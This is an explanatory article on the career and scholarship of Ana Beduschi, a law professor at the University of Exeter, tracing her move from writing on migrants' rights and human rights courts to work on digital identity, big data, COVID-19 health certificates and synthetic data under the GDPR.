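# Ana Beduschi: a legal career in human rights, migration and technology

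## Who is Ana Beduschi, and what path led to a chair at Exeter?

Ana Beduschi is a professor of law at the University of Exeter, in south-west England. She works on international human rights law and how it applies to migration, personal data and artificial intelligence. This law consists of the treaties and rulings that bind states to respect the rights of people under their jurisdiction. Her first publications, from 2008, were about refugees and other migrants, but nearly all her publications since 2018 have dealt with technology.

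The University of Exeter's undated staff profile, *Professor Ana Beduschi*, gives the fullest account of her career, with its newest entries from 2024. Other pages add details and sometimes list different roles.

### Training in Brazil and France

Beduschi earned her first law degree in 2000 at UNESP, a public university of the state of São Paulo in Brazil, and joined the São Paulo bar the next year. An older profile on The Conversation, a news site that publishes articles by academics, gives the same degrees and dates. It adds little confirmation, because its wording is so close to that of her Exeter profile that the two probably share a source. Neither profile mentions any time in legal practice.

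By 2003 she had a second law degree, from the University of Montpellier 1 in southern France. She followed it with a Maîtrise in international and European law in 2004 and a Master 2 in European human rights law in 2005. In the French system of the time, the three degrees were closer to stages of a single course of study. The Maîtrise marked the fourth year of university, and the Master 2 marked the fifth and opened the way to a doctorate. The Exeter profile translates the three as an LLB (a bachelor's degree in law) and two LLMs (master's degrees), which makes them look like separate courses.

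Beduschi earned her PhD in 2011 in the law faculty at Montpellier, where she belonged to IDEDH, the faculty's institute of European human rights law. She published two articles in the institute's journal in 2008. An author's note in Forced Migration Review's *Reception of asylum seekers with disabilities in Europe*, which she signed Ana Beduschi-Ortiz, describes her as a doctoral student there. The web version of that article is dated 2012, but Exeter's list dates it to 2010, which fits the note better. She also published outside migration, including a 2011 article on the concept of loyalty in French administrative law.

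The Exeter profile doesn't give the thesis title or name the supervisor. In the year of the PhD, Editions Universitaires Européennes published her book on the basic social rights of third-country nationals, people who are not citizens of any EU member state. The book could be the published thesis, but the shared year is weak evidence, and Exeter lists the book without connecting it to the thesis.

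She may also have taught at Montpellier. The Org's *Ana Beduschi*, a page on a website of organisation charts, lists posts there as a university lecturer and a research fellow, but gives no source or dates for them. The academic employment listed in Exeter's own biography starts in 2012.

### How a treaty right binds a state

A human rights treaty begins as an agreement between governments. A government signs the text, parliament approves it in most countries, and the state accepts the treaty's duties as law by ratifying it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the state must then perform the treaty in good faith and cannot use its own domestic law as an excuse for breaking it.

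Under Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 Council of Europe treaty, a state owes the Convention's rights to everyone within its jurisdiction, whatever their nationality. An irregular migrant, someone who enters or stays in a country without legal permission, can therefore claim those rights against the state. Jurisdiction is mostly territorial, but it can extend beyond a state's borders. In *Hirsi Jamaa v. Italy* (2012), Italian vessels had intercepted Somali and Eritrean migrants on the high seas and taken them back to Libya. The European Court of Human Rights held that people aboard Italian military ships were under Italy's jurisdiction, and that Italy had violated the migrants' rights.

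The three countries of Beduschi's career have different rules on whether a person can use a treaty before a local judge. The French constitution ranks ratified treaties above ordinary statutes. British judges could apply rights from the European Convention on Human Rights directly only after Parliament passed the Human Rights Act 1998. In Brazil, the Supreme Court decided in 2008 that human rights treaties rank above ordinary statutes but below the constitution, unless Congress has approved them by the special majorities required for a constitutional amendment.

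Some binding rights, such as the ban on torture, allow no exceptions, but others can be limited. Article 8 of the Convention protects private life, but a state may interfere with it if the interference is authorised by law, serves a legitimate aim such as public health, and is necessary in a democratic society. Judges decide whether it is necessary largely by weighing the harm to the person against the public benefit.

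Human rights law is harder to apply to companies because its treaties place duties on states. A person harmed by a private firm usually has to argue that the state failed to regulate it. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, from 2011, firms themselves should respect rights, but the principles lack the force of a treaty.

### The three courts

Beduschi's early research draws on the rulings of three international courts, which are easy to confuse.

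The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies the European Convention on Human Rights in the 46 states of the Council of Europe, an organisation separate from the EU. People can complain to it directly once they have tried the remedies available at home. Its judgments bind the losing state, and it can award compensation but cannot repeal a statute. A committee of the member governments checks whether the state has complied, and some states take years to do so.

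The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law for the 27 member states. Human rights are only part of its work. It applies the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Individuals seldom reach the court directly. More often, a national judge pauses a case, asks the court how to read a piece of EU law, and then decides the case using the answer. The court's rulings can have a strong effect because national judges must set aside domestic law that conflicts with EU law. It can also fine governments, which the Strasbourg court cannot. In June 2024 it ordered Hungary to pay €200 million, plus €1 million for each further day of delay, for not carrying out an earlier ruling on asylum. EU law also distinguishes between people by status much more than the Convention does. A third-country national generally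 has weaker rights to live and work in the EU than an EU citizen has, and much of Beduschi's early writing is about that difference.

In 2013 and 2014 Beduschi gave talks titled "The Ox and the Unicorn?", comparing the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and its regional system with their European counterparts. The court sits in San José, Costa Rica, and applies the American Convention on Human Rights of 1969. Victims cannot bring a case there themselves, but they can petition the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington, which may refer the case to the court if the state has accepted its jurisdiction. Brazil did so in 1998, two years before Beduschi graduated, but the United States and Canada never have. As well as awarding compensation, the court has ordered states to reopen criminal investigations, rewrite laws and apologise in public.

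### From lecturer to professor

Beduschi joined Exeter in 2012 (in September, according to The Org). According to her University of Exeter profile, she was a Lecturer until 2016, a Senior Lecturer until 2019 and an Associate Professor until 2022. She now holds a personal chair, a professorship that a British university creates for a particular person, normally by promotion. The profile gives no start date for the chair, but it probably began in 2022, when her previous post ended.

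The move also changed the language she published in. Most of her publications on Exeter's list are in French up to 2011, and almost all are in English from 2012 on.

In 2017 she was a visiting fellow at the Max Planck Institute for Comparative Public Law and International Law in Heidelberg. In 2019 she went to the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights to study what artificial intelligence means for states' human rights obligations. The Academy's interview with her that October, *Our New Visiting Fellow* (2019), still calls her a Senior Lecturer, so she was probably promoted to Associate Professor in the last weeks of that year, unless the Academy was using an old title.

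According to Exeter, Beduschi held a second Geneva fellowship in 2021–2022. The Geneva Academy's *Disruptive Technologies and Rights-Based Resilience* describes a research project she also carried out for the Academy in those years. The Geneva Science-Policy Interface funded it, and the partner was the B-Tech Project, through which the UN human rights office advises on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Beduschi consulted companies, officials, academics and civil society groups, and wrote papers on gaps in existing regulation, some of them with Isabel Ebert. Participants included people from the European Commission and the European Parliament, which were then negotiating new EU laws on online platforms. In November 2022, a month before the project ended, the UN office launched a tool that lets policymakers check whether a planned measure for the technology sector fits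 the Guiding Principles. The Academy says research from the project contributed to the tool, but offers no evidence on whether any government has changed a law after using it.

### Roles at Exeter

The university's pages give Beduschi several titles, most likely because they date from different years. Her Exeter profile, from about 2024, lists her as Director of the Research Centre for Science, Culture and the Law and Co-Director of Postgraduate Research at the Law School. In July 2026, the University of Exeter's *Law School* page listed her as one of three Co-Directors of Research and Impact, with Rebecca Probert and Stephen Skinner. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Ana Beduschi* describes that role more narrowly, as covering funding. The research post therefore appears to be her current one, and the postgraduate post an earlier one.

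It is less clear whether she still directs the centre, known as SCuLE. The University of Exeter's list of SCuLE researchers includes Beduschi but names no director. The university's *About us* page for SCuLE describes it as a research group whose subjects include intellectual property, medical law, environmental law and cultural heritage. Her own fields are a little unusual there, as only two other people on the list give data protection and privacy as a specialism.

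Outside the Law School, she has a post at the Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence, which Exeter founded in 2018 to bring its departments together on those subjects. The 2024 profile describes her as an affiliated academic. By February 2026, the University of Exeter's *Institute for Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* page listed her on the senior management team as Interim Strategic Lead for "AI for a Fair and Inclusive Society". The institute's other three themes are sustainability, health and the technical foundations of the field, and their leads are also interim.

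### Teaching, supervision and advice

Three of the four modules on Beduschi's Exeter profile are about technology: Technology and Human Rights Law, Artificial Intelligence and the Law, and Human Rights and Digital Technologies. The fourth is Constitutional and Administrative Law, a standard part of an English law degree, and none of the four is a course on migration.

Her older interest in migration is more visible in her doctoral students' work. Of the four students named in her profile, one studies how training helps judges decide asylum cases, and another studies the right of asylum seekers in Greece to private and family life. The other two work on artificial intelligence, one on its regulation and one on its relation to the environment. Beduschi co-supervises all four with academics outside law, in geography, sociology, politics, computer science and engineering.

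She also advises several outside bodies. Toronto Metropolitan University lists her under the international advisory board of Bridging Divides, its research programme on migrant integration. The University of Exeter lists her as a board member of the Ethical Data Initiative, which it runs with the Technical University of Munich to promote responsible work with data. According to The Org, she has been an evaluator and external expert for the European Commission since 2015. This claim comes from the same unsourced page as the Montpellier posts, though such work would be ordinary for an academic of her standing.

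### Who paid for the research

The profile lists five projects, all funded with money that came originally from the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the UK's public funder of social science. The ESRC is part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency. ESRC money reaches researchers by two routes, and the route affects how much we can infer about a researcher from a grant.

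For an ordinary research grant, an academic applies directly to the ESRC. Outside experts review the proposal, which competes with others from across the country. The ESRC normally pays 80% of the full cost of a successful project, and the university pays the rest. Beduschi has one such grant on the list, for a study of COVID-19 health certificates. The University of Exeter's *culture and society* page gives its value as £98,714 and its dates as June 2020 to December 2021, and names Beduschi as principal investigator, the person responsible for leading the project.

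Under an Impact Acceleration Account (IAA), the ESRC gives a university a block of money, which the university hands out in small awards to bring research into policy and practice. These awards fund things like training, toolkits and work with charities or government departments. Because the university picks the winners, an IAA award is good evidence that colleagues saw a practical use for the work, but weaker evidence of how it would fare in national competition. IAA awards funded Beduschi's other four projects. One was a scoping study on digital identity, one contributed to a UN study of children deprived of liberty, and two concerned the rights of migrant children.

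## What did Beduschi write about migrants' rights before turning to technology?

Between 2008 and 2018, Beduschi wrote mainly about migrants' legal rights and how far migrants can use them. She first wrote about EU law on refugees and foreign workers, then compared human rights courts, and finally wrote about migrant children.

### Refugees and foreign workers, in French

The earliest entries on Beduschi's University of Exeter publication list are two long articles from 2008. One is about how a person obtains "international protection", the EU's term for refugee status and subsidiary protection, and the other is about the different rights attached to each status. Refugee status is for people with a well-founded fear of persecution for a reason such as religion or political opinion. Subsidiary protection covers people who don't meet that definition but face serious harm at home, such as torture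 or the indiscriminate violence of a war.

Under the EU directive then in force, which member states had to write into their own legislation, refugees received a residence permit for at least three years and people with subsidiary protection received one for at least one year. States could also limit social assistance for people with subsidiary protection to "core benefits". The EU narrowed some of these differences in 2011.

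Beduschi then turned to social rights, such as the rights to social security and fair working conditions. A 2010 book chapter covered EU social law, and a 2011 article for a Montreal research centre covered integration through social rights. The book on third-country nationals also appeared in 2011. She gave talks on skilled women migrants and on people displaced by environmental change, but the list includes no publications on either subject.

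### Police custody in France

The 2014 article *Detention of Undocumented Immigrants and the Judicial Impact of the CJEU's Decisions* examines how France responded when the Court of Justice of the EU limited the jailing of irregular migrants. The EU's Returns Directive of 2008 sets out the steps for removing such migrants. The state orders the person to leave, normally allows time to do so voluntarily, and may use force only if that fails. Detention is a last resort and may be used only for the purpose of removal.

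In two 2011 rulings, the court tested national criminal law against these steps. Hassen El Dridi, an Algerian in Italy, ignored an order to leave within five days and received a one-year jail term, according to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch*. The court held that Italy could not jail him for this, because prison would delay the removal the directive was meant to achieve. The second case, *Achughbabian*, began with a street identity check near Paris. As the French magistrate Poissonnier (2012) recounts in *Etranger en simple situation irrégulière*, a 19-year-old Armenian could not show that he was in the country legally. French law punished illegal stay with up to a year in prison. The court ruled that France could not impose a prison sentence before completing the removal procedure, but could do so afterwards if the person still had no good reason for staying.

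The French authorities disagreed about the consequences. In *The paradox between minimal protection and deportation mania* (2013), Gisti, a French group that gives immigrants legal support, records that the Constitutional Council upheld the offence of illegal stay. In July 2012 the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, ruled that police could not hold someone in custody for illegal stay alone. French law allowed such custody only for offences punishable by prison, and EU law now ruled out prison for most of these migrants. At the end of that year, Parliament abolished the offence of simple illegal stay and created a new form of custody, of up to 16 hours, for checking whether a foreigner may be in France.

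Beduschi argues that the Court of Cassation's reading of the EU rulings had the harmful side effect of helping to turn detention from an exceptional last resort into an ordinary tool against illegal immigration. This is probably because, as Gisti reports, the French court would allow a prison sentence only if the migrant had already faced coercive measures and spent the maximum 45 days in immigration detention. Detaining migrants for the full period therefore became a step towards prosecuting them.

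Later events fit her worry but don't prove it. In 2018 France doubled the maximum detention period to 90 days, and the Global Detention Project's *Immigration Detention in France* (2018) described detention there as longer, more widespread and harder to contest. But Parliament made that change, and could have done so whatever the judges had said in 2012. The EU court also continued to limit French practice. PILA's *CJEU finds imprisonment solely on grounds of illegal entry* (2016) reports that in *Affum* (2016) the court extended the protection for people staying illegally to those who had entered illegally. The case concerned a Ghanaian woman whom French police had arrested on a bus at the Channel Tunnel. Cornelisse and Moraru are more hopeful than Beduschi. In *Judicial Interactions on the European Return Directive*, they describe exchanges between national and EU judges as turning the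 liberty of irregular migrants into a human right.

### Does a single permit give real social rights?

The Single Permit Directive of 2011 is about migrants who are in the EU legally. It combines permission to live and work in one document, and gives workers from outside the EU a common set of rights to be treated equally with a state's own nationals. By 2021 member states were issuing about 2.9 million of these permits a year, according to EUobserver's *EU 'single permit' risks migrant exploitation*.

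In *An Empty Shell*, Beduschi (2015) accepts that the directive improved protection but finds the rights it grants incomplete. After difficult negotiations between governments, the final text excluded several groups of workers. It also let states restrict social rights, which she thinks could hold back integration. She concludes that third-country workers' social rights still depend largely on each state's political will.

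Family benefits show how the restrictions work. By default, the directive gives third-country workers equal treatment in social security, so they should receive child benefit on the same terms as citizens. But a state may refuse family benefits to people permitted to work for six months or less, people admitted as students, and people who work on a visa. Two parents in similar jobs can therefore have different rights because one came on a student permit.

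A case decided two years after the article suggests her conclusion is a little too strong. Italy had refused a benefit for large, low-income families to Kerly Del Rosario Martinez Silva, a mother of three with a single permit. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled in her favour in 2017, because a state can rely on the exceptions only if it has clearly said it will, and Italy had not. Whether a state opts out depends on political will, but judges can enforce the right if the state hasn't opted out.

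The EU replaced the directive in April 2024 with a revised version, or recast. According to the EU Migration Law Blog's *The Recast Single Permit Directive*, states had until 21 May 2026 to put it into national law. The main gain is that workers can now change employers without losing the permit, though a state may make them stay with the first employer for up to six months. They can also keep the permit through at least three months of unemployment. *Precarity prevented or reinforced*, a study of the negotiations, identifies the right to change employers as their central issue.

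The recast left the family benefit exceptions largely in place and still excludes seasonal and posted workers. Separate directives cover some of the excluded groups but give them different rights. The EU Migration Law Blog's *Recasting the Single Permit Directive* says this patchwork contributes to highly segmented labour markets, a concern similar to Beduschi's complaint about fragmentation. Her main criticisms therefore still apply to the new directive.

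### The Inter-American Court and irregular migrants

Beduschi's other 2015 article, *The Contribution of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, examines how much the court has done for people without legal status. She starts with OC-18, an advisory opinion from 2003. Advisory opinions answer general legal questions instead of deciding disputes. Mexico requested this one after the US Supreme Court refused back pay to undocumented workers dismissed for trade union activity. The Inter-American Court replied that a state may deny a migrant entry or a work permit, but that anyone who is working has the same labour rights as other workers.

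Beduschi likes the outcome but not the court's reasoning. The court had classed equality and non-discrimination as *jus cogens*, rules so basic that no state can opt out of them, even by treaty. This was a way to bind the United States, which has never ratified the American Convention. A rule has that force only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it, and the court offered little evidence that states did.

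She also doubts that every state owes this duty to the whole international community. International law recognises such a duty for racial discrimination, but nationality is different because states lawfully distinguish between citizens and foreigners when deciding who may enter or stay. She is not persuaded that the rule binds private employers directly, either. Her reasoning here is the most rigorous in the article, and it weakens the case for a result she favours.

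OC-18 still had some influence. The Inter-American Commission relied on it in a case about a Chilean rule that barred foreigners from practising as lawyers. Two judges of the European Court of Human Rights cited it in a separate opinion on France's expulsion of a Brazilian. Beduschi calls its effect outside Latin America modest.

Throughout, the article compares the Inter-American Court with the European Court of Human Rights. Both courts regard irregular migrants as vulnerable. The European Court mostly uses this vulnerability to decide whether treatment was bad enough to count as inhuman or degrading. The Inter-American Court goes further and forbids states to discriminate by migration status when they guarantee human rights, including fair legal procedure.

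The two courts also differ in what they order a state to do. In *Velez Loor v. Panama* (2010), about an Ecuadorian man imprisoned in Panama for entering illegally, the Inter-American Court ordered compensation, a criminal investigation, separate detention facilities for migrants and training for officials. The Strasbourg court mostly awards money. Beduschi suggests that its judges could learn from the Inter-American rulings on irregular workers and migrant children. She slightly overstates the contrast, since the Strasbourg court can also demand wider reforms through "pilot judgments", as it did over Italy's overcrowded prisons in 2013.

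Beduschi acknowledges that states often fail to carry out the Inter-American Court's orders. By 2013 Panama had set up only two detention centres for migrants, and had not clearly shown that they met the court's standard. The Dominican Republic had still not made the public apology or the changes to birth registration that the court ordered in 2005. She blames the wide range of orders, governments that promise more than they deliver, and the lack of a political body to press them to comply. The court is also short of money. Its 2014 budget was about $2.7 million, compared with €67.7 million for the European Court of Human Rights.

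Beduschi thinks the breadth of the court's orders is one reason states don't comply, yet she wants the court to keep imposing strong obligations and to be firmer with states that ignore them. She doesn't say which orders the court should drop if it has to choose.

### Vulnerability and migrant children

Vulnerability became the main subject of her article *Vulnerability on Trial* (2018). She presented versions of it in Winnipeg in 2016 and Oxford in 2017 before it appeared in the *Boston University International Law Journal*. Human rights treaties do not expressly mention vulnerability, but courts increasingly use the concept when deciding what a state owes someone. Beduschi combines it with the best interests principle, under which a child's interests must be a primary consideration in decisions about that child. She argues that using the two together reveals a greater duty of protection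 and care.

In *Popov v. France* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights considered France's detention of a couple from Kazakhstan with a five-month-old baby and a three-year-old. The court said that a child's extreme vulnerability outweighs the fact of being in the country illegally. Two cases against Malta show how much a finding of vulnerability can depend on age. In one, the court found two detained asylum seekers aged 16 and 17 more vulnerable than the adults held there. In the other, the authorities had assessed the applicant as an adult, and the court found her no more vulnerable than other adult asylum seekers, although it accepted that her journey had probably been traumatic.

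Critics of the concept of vulnerability warn that it can stigmatise whole groups and present them as helpless. Beduschi responds by proposing "composite vulnerability". She argues that judges should consider how a child's age, sex, disability, mental health and migration status combine, while recognising that children also have some capacity to cope and make decisions. The term applies when two or more of these factors are present, but she insists that it must not become a checklist for excluding children who score too low.

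The definition is weaker than the advice that goes with it. Every migrant child meets the two-factor test by being both a child and a migrant, so the test leaves it to the individual assessment to distinguish between them. Her choice of cases also limits what she can prove. For ill-treatment and detention, she selected only rulings on migrant children that explicitly mention vulnerability. These rulings show how judges use the idea, but not whether children do better when judges use it.

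Later writers still find the concept of vulnerability unsettled. *Vulnerability's legal life* describes it as rarely defined and incoherent in migration law. In Strasbourg Observers (2025), a judge says courts take vulnerability seriously but admits judges are not always immune to stereotypes.

### Projects and evidence to official bodies

Alongside the article, Beduschi ran practical projects on migrant children, funded by Exeter's Impact Acceleration Account. One examined how Greece, France and the UK protected these children's rights. Another produced training and a toolkit for charity workers in Greece and the UK. *Protecting Migrant Children's Rights*, which she published with K. Patsianta in 2017, is probably the toolkit. The University of Exeter lists the projects' titles and funders, but not their recommendations or how many charities used the training.

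In 2016 Beduschi, Patsianta and the Exeter geographer Nick Gill sent the UN Committee on Migrant Workers a submission on children travelling without their parents. It covered the law and evidence from practice in Greece. The following year that committee and the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child issued joint guidance saying that states should never detain children because of their migration status. The submission may have been part of the preparation for that guidance, but only the timing suggests this.

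A third funded project contributed to the UN Global Study on Children Deprived of Liberty, published in 2019. The study estimated that states detain at least 330,000 children a year for migration-related reasons, and said this is never in a child's best interests. That conclusion goes further than the example in Beduschi's article on vulnerability, where she wrote that states should not put children in detention centres unsuited to them. Exeter doesn't specify what its team contributed.

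Beduschi also gave written evidence (UME0008) to the House of Lords European Union Committee's inquiry into unaccompanied children in the EU. The resulting report, *Children in crisis* (2016), counted 88,245 asylum applications from such children in 2015. It found a "huge gap between theory and practice" in how states applied the best interests principle, and called for a harmonised system of guardians and better data. Beduschi had similar concerns, but so did many other witnesses. The report's first two chapters cite seven other written submissions but not hers. It is unclear whether her submission influenced the recommendations.

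## How did the research move from migration to data, identity and privacy?

Beduschi turned to technology while she was still writing about migrant children. Her first technology project, a small study of digital identity, began in December 2016, more than a year before *Vulnerability on Trial* appeared.

### Proving who you are without papers

A digital identity is the set of electronic records and credentials a person uses to prove who they are. The study ran until June 2017 with £3,000 from Exeter's Impact Acceleration Account, according to the University of Exeter's *Building Digital Identities* page. Beduschi led it, working with the geographer Jonathan Cinnamon, the computer scientist Chunbo Luo and Joss Langford of Coelition, a group that promotes a technical standard for recording everyday behaviour as data.

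When Beduschi, Cinnamon and colleagues published *Building Digital Identities* in 2017, about 1.5 billion people had no official proof of identity, and the UN had set a goal of legal identity for all by 2030. States normally build identity on a birth certificate, so refugees who have lost their papers may struggle to get any others. The paper considered whether people could instead prove their identity through their behaviour, using the traces left by phone calls, payments and web browsing. This "soft" identity depends on a record of the same person over time rather than on one official act, such as issuing a birth certificate.

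The report argues that behavioural data has a clear role alongside existing identity systems, but also describes how such systems can harm the people they are meant to include. Once a country introduces identity cards, officials may start treating long-term residents without one as foreigners. In India, some women who had been saving money in secret risked exposing their savings to their husbands and relatives when they had to open bank accounts. Beduschi's migration research also contributed directly to the report, which uses the idea of "composite vulnerability" from her then unpublished article on migrant children.

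The case for behavioural data is weak because it rests on a one-day workshop and a review of existing research, with no trial, and Coelition had an interest in the outcome. Many countries also require an official document to register a SIM card, so people without one may have little phone data in their own name.

### Must states use big data to save migrants?

In *The Big Data of International Migration* (2018), Beduschi applied this kind of data to migration, her earlier subject. Migrants use phones and search engines to plan their journeys, and states can combine the resulting data with other sources, such as the position signals ships broadcast. She cites Pew Research Center findings that searches in Turkey for the Arabic word for "Greece" closely tracked the number of refugees crossing the Aegean in 2015 and 2016. Governments could use such patterns to prepare housing and schools. She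 goes further, arguing that they sometimes have a legal duty to use them to prevent deaths at sea.

The right to life requires states not to kill people and to take reasonable steps to protect them. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights said a state breaches this duty if it knew, or should have known, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life and failed to take reasonable action. The duty must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden. Beduschi draws an analogy with natural disasters, for which the court has required states to prepare when the hazards are foreseeable. She argues that a state that can use satellites to predict a tsunami must do so.

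She concludes that a state must use big data to prevent migrant deaths if it meets three conditions:

- It has the technical ability, as shown by its use of such technology in a related field.
- The burden is neither impossible nor disproportionate.
- It is reasonable to believe that this is the most effective way to fulfil the duty.

Mass surveillance helps to prove the first condition, because a government that analyses phone data to find terrorists can hardly claim to lack the skill to look for boats in distress.

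The argument has two legal difficulties. The first is that search data can show that a route is dangerous, but *Osman* concerned risks to identified people. The disaster cases help because the duty in them covered whole communities. The second is jurisdiction. Beduschi limits the duty to migrants in a state's territory, including its territorial waters, or in an area it effectively controls, and leaves aside the separate duty to rescue under the law of the sea. Territorial waters normally extend only 12 nautical miles from the coast, and many migrants drown further out.

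A later case widened the duty but also showed that more data might not help much. In a decision published in 2021, the UN Human Rights Committee found that Italy had jurisdiction over people whose boat sank in international waters in 2013, killing more than 200. Italy already knew about the danger because passengers had phoned its authorities for help. Beduschi's own examples are similar. She writes that European governments had forecasts and statistics before the large arrivals of 2015 but responded poorly, and that Italy ended its main rescue operation in 2014 although the route was known to be deadly. In these cases, the states seem to have lacked the will to act more than they lacked information.

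Beduschi finds that states have no general duty to use big data against trafficking and ill-treatment, because they are less likely to know about these risks. Such a duty may still arise in specific circumstances.

She also warns that governments could use the same data to find migrants and push them back before anyone has examined their asylum claims, and that traffickers could use it to find victims. Even when a state wants to protect migrants, any interference with their privacy must be necessary and proportionate. She therefore wants states to regulate the collection and storage of this data before they use it widely. This is hard to reconcile with her main argument, because a state that already meets her conditions would have to use the data before the rules existed.

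### Digital identity and discrimination

Beduschi returned to identity in *Digital Identity: Contemporary Challenges for Data Protection, Privacy and Non-Discrimination Rights*, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2019. Digital identities raise privacy and data protection concerns because they use personal data, such as fingerprints or a date of birth. Each identity check can also record where someone went and what they asked for. A refugee who needs a digital identity to receive food cannot easily refuse one.

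Beduschi argues that being visible to the authorities can both protect and endanger a person. Asylum seekers who cannot prove their identity and age may struggle to gain legal status, and a digital identity could help them. But it could also make discrimination more "efficient" against groups such as Myanmar's Rohingya minority by making their ethnicity easier to see, according to the University of Exeter's announcement of the article. "Technology alone cannot protect human rights or prevent discrimination," Beduschi says in the announcement.

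Her worry soon proved realistic. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that Bangladesh had given Myanmar data on Rohingya refugees, and that many of the refugees had not given informed consent. The UN refugee agency, which had helped to collect the data, disputed the claim about consent.

### What Beduschi has said about the change

In an October 2019 interview with the Geneva Academy, Beduschi says her main aims are to advance scholarship and inform policymaking. At the time, companies and governments were publishing many sets of ethical principles for artificial intelligence. She calls ethics "only one relevant aspect" because human rights law already provides a legally binding framework. For example, police software that leads officers to target people by race can put a state in breach of the ban on discrimination, even if the state has never signed an ethics charter. The argument is weaker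 for private companies, since human rights treaties bind states.

In the interview, she explains why she thinks artificial intelligence matters for human rights, but not why she moved to the subject from migration law. Her publications show how the subjects connect. The 2018 article cites both the digital identity study and *Vulnerability on Trial*. The University of Exeter's publication list includes talks on big data and migration in Naples and St Louis in autumn 2017, and no later work on migration that leaves out technology. This suggests a gradual shift, but the list doesn't show whether funding, new colleagues or a change of interest caused it.

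She also continued to work on migration. In 2020 she published an article on artificial intelligence in migration management. Her MyData speaker page, for a conference on personal data, describes her research as about digital technology but lists international migration as one of her specialisms.

### COVID-19 certificates

The pandemic made proof of identity and health a concern for almost everyone. According to the University of Exeter's *COVID-19* page, the UK government said in 2020 that it would consider "immunity passports" as part of its plan for leaving lockdown. Beduschi's £98,714 ESRC grant paid for a project on health status certificates, which show vaccination, a test result or recovery from COVID-19.

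The project investigated how certificates would affect privacy and other rights, and whether governments could reduce the harm. Beduschi interviewed experts and studied the limits that courts place on restrictions of rights. The interview transcripts are now in the UK Data Service's archive (Beduschi, 2022, *COVID-19*). Beduschi (2021) points out in *Covid-19 health status certificates* that a certificate has to be combined with an identity check. A vaccination record is of little use at an airport unless staff know that it belongs to the person holding it.

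In 2020 Beduschi advised governments to balance individual rights and public health fairly, and not to introduce certificates on a mass scale until everyone could obtain and afford a test. Otherwise, people without access to tests would lack freedoms that others had regained. In *Rethinking digital identity for post-COVID-19 societies* (2021), she added that digital identity systems must protect privacy whatever technology they use, and that designers must consider their wider effects on human rights. Her Exeter profile lists coverage of the work by 11 news outlets, including CNN, the BBC and Le Figaro.

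Governments followed this approach to different degrees. The EU's travel certificate, which ran from July 2021 to June 2023, accepted vaccination, recovery or a negative test. It contained limited data, and the rules barred border officials and transport companies from keeping it. England required a pass for nightclubs and large events for about six weeks from December 2021, and accepted a negative result from a free test.

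France moved further from her advice. It required a pass for restaurants and long-distance trains from August 2021, then ended free tests for most unvaccinated adults that October. From January 2022 a negative test was no longer enough for adults to enter many public places.

The EU scheme resembles her advice, but this is weak evidence that she influenced it, because EU data protection law already required many of the same safeguards. Her full recommendations also came out on 31 August 2021, after the EU and French schemes had started.

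### Does the law protect synthetic data?

Beduschi's article *Synthetic data protection* (2024) is about synthetic data, which a model generates to reproduce the statistical patterns of real data. For example, a hospital could train a model on its patients' records and then give researchers records of invented patients.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers only personal data, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A person may be identifiable without being named, for example from a date of birth, postcode and job together. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data.

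The GDPR usually applies when someone makes synthetic data, because the model learns from real people's records. It also covers partly synthetic data if the real information left in it can identify someone. But in a fully synthetic dataset, no row is meant to describe a real person. If nobody can be identified from it, the GDPR doesn't apply, so whoever holds the data has no GDPR duty to justify using it or to tell people about it.

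Fully synthetic data may still carry some risk of re-identification. A model can fit its training data too closely and reproduce an unusual patient's record almost exactly. An attacker may also be able to work out whether a particular person's record was in the original data. Beduschi points out that the law is unclear about how much risk is enough for the GDPR to apply. Two careful companies could therefore disagree about whether the regulation covers the same dataset.

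In September 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for an organisation that can reverse the coding, but not for a recipient that cannot identify anyone. By the same reasoning, a synthetic dataset might be personal data for its maker but not for a customer.

Beduschi proposes guidelines for all synthetic data, whether or not it counts as personal. Producers should label it as synthetic and explain how they generated it. She also calls for clear procedures for holding them accountable and safeguards against harmful uses, such as those that repeat biases in the original records. The advantage is that these duties wouldn't depend on the uncertain test for re-identification. But guidelines are a fairly weak remedy compared with the binding law she had stressed in 2019, and fairness is much harder to check than labelling.

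Ravn (2025), in *Towards synthetic data justice for development*, examines synthetic data in a field that Beduschi covered in her 2018 article. Since 2021, the UN's International Organization for Migration has worked with Microsoft Research and several charities to release four synthetic datasets on human trafficking. The 2025 version draws on the records of more than 222,000 survivors. The partners had previously protected survivors by removing records with rare combinations of details, which lost 40% of the cases. Synthetic data avoided that loss. The later releases also use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the published data.

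Ravn accepts that the datasets produce new knowledge, but argues that protecting each individual may not protect the group. Statistics about trafficked people can affect how others treat them, even if nobody can identify any of them. Synthetic records can also contain combinations of characteristics that appear nowhere in the original data. Ravn uses the term "synthetic-washing" for the danger that people who trust the data's privacy will overlook unequal power over it. But the evidence of actual harm is limited. Ravn studied public documents and interviewed three people involved in producing the datasets, but no survivors.

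Ravn cites Beduschi's 2018 and 2024 articles as work to build on, and doesn't set out to test her proposed rules. The concern about groups supports Beduschi's view that rules should cover synthetic data even when it identifies nobody. It also shows a gap in her proposals, because labels and accountability procedures wouldn't by themselves give survivors a say in how others use data about them.

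## What has Beduschi argued and found about artificial intelligence?

Beduschi's work on artificial intelligence (AI) is mostly about how governments and aid agencies use it on migrants and refugees. She accepts many of these uses, on conditions she has developed in articles since 2020.

### Preparing for migrants or keeping them out

Beduschi published *International migration management in the age of artificial intelligence* in the journal *Migration Studies* in 2020. Many of the systems she describes were early experiments. Germany had piloted software that recognises an asylum seeker's dialect, and Sweden had used machine learning to forecast arrivals.

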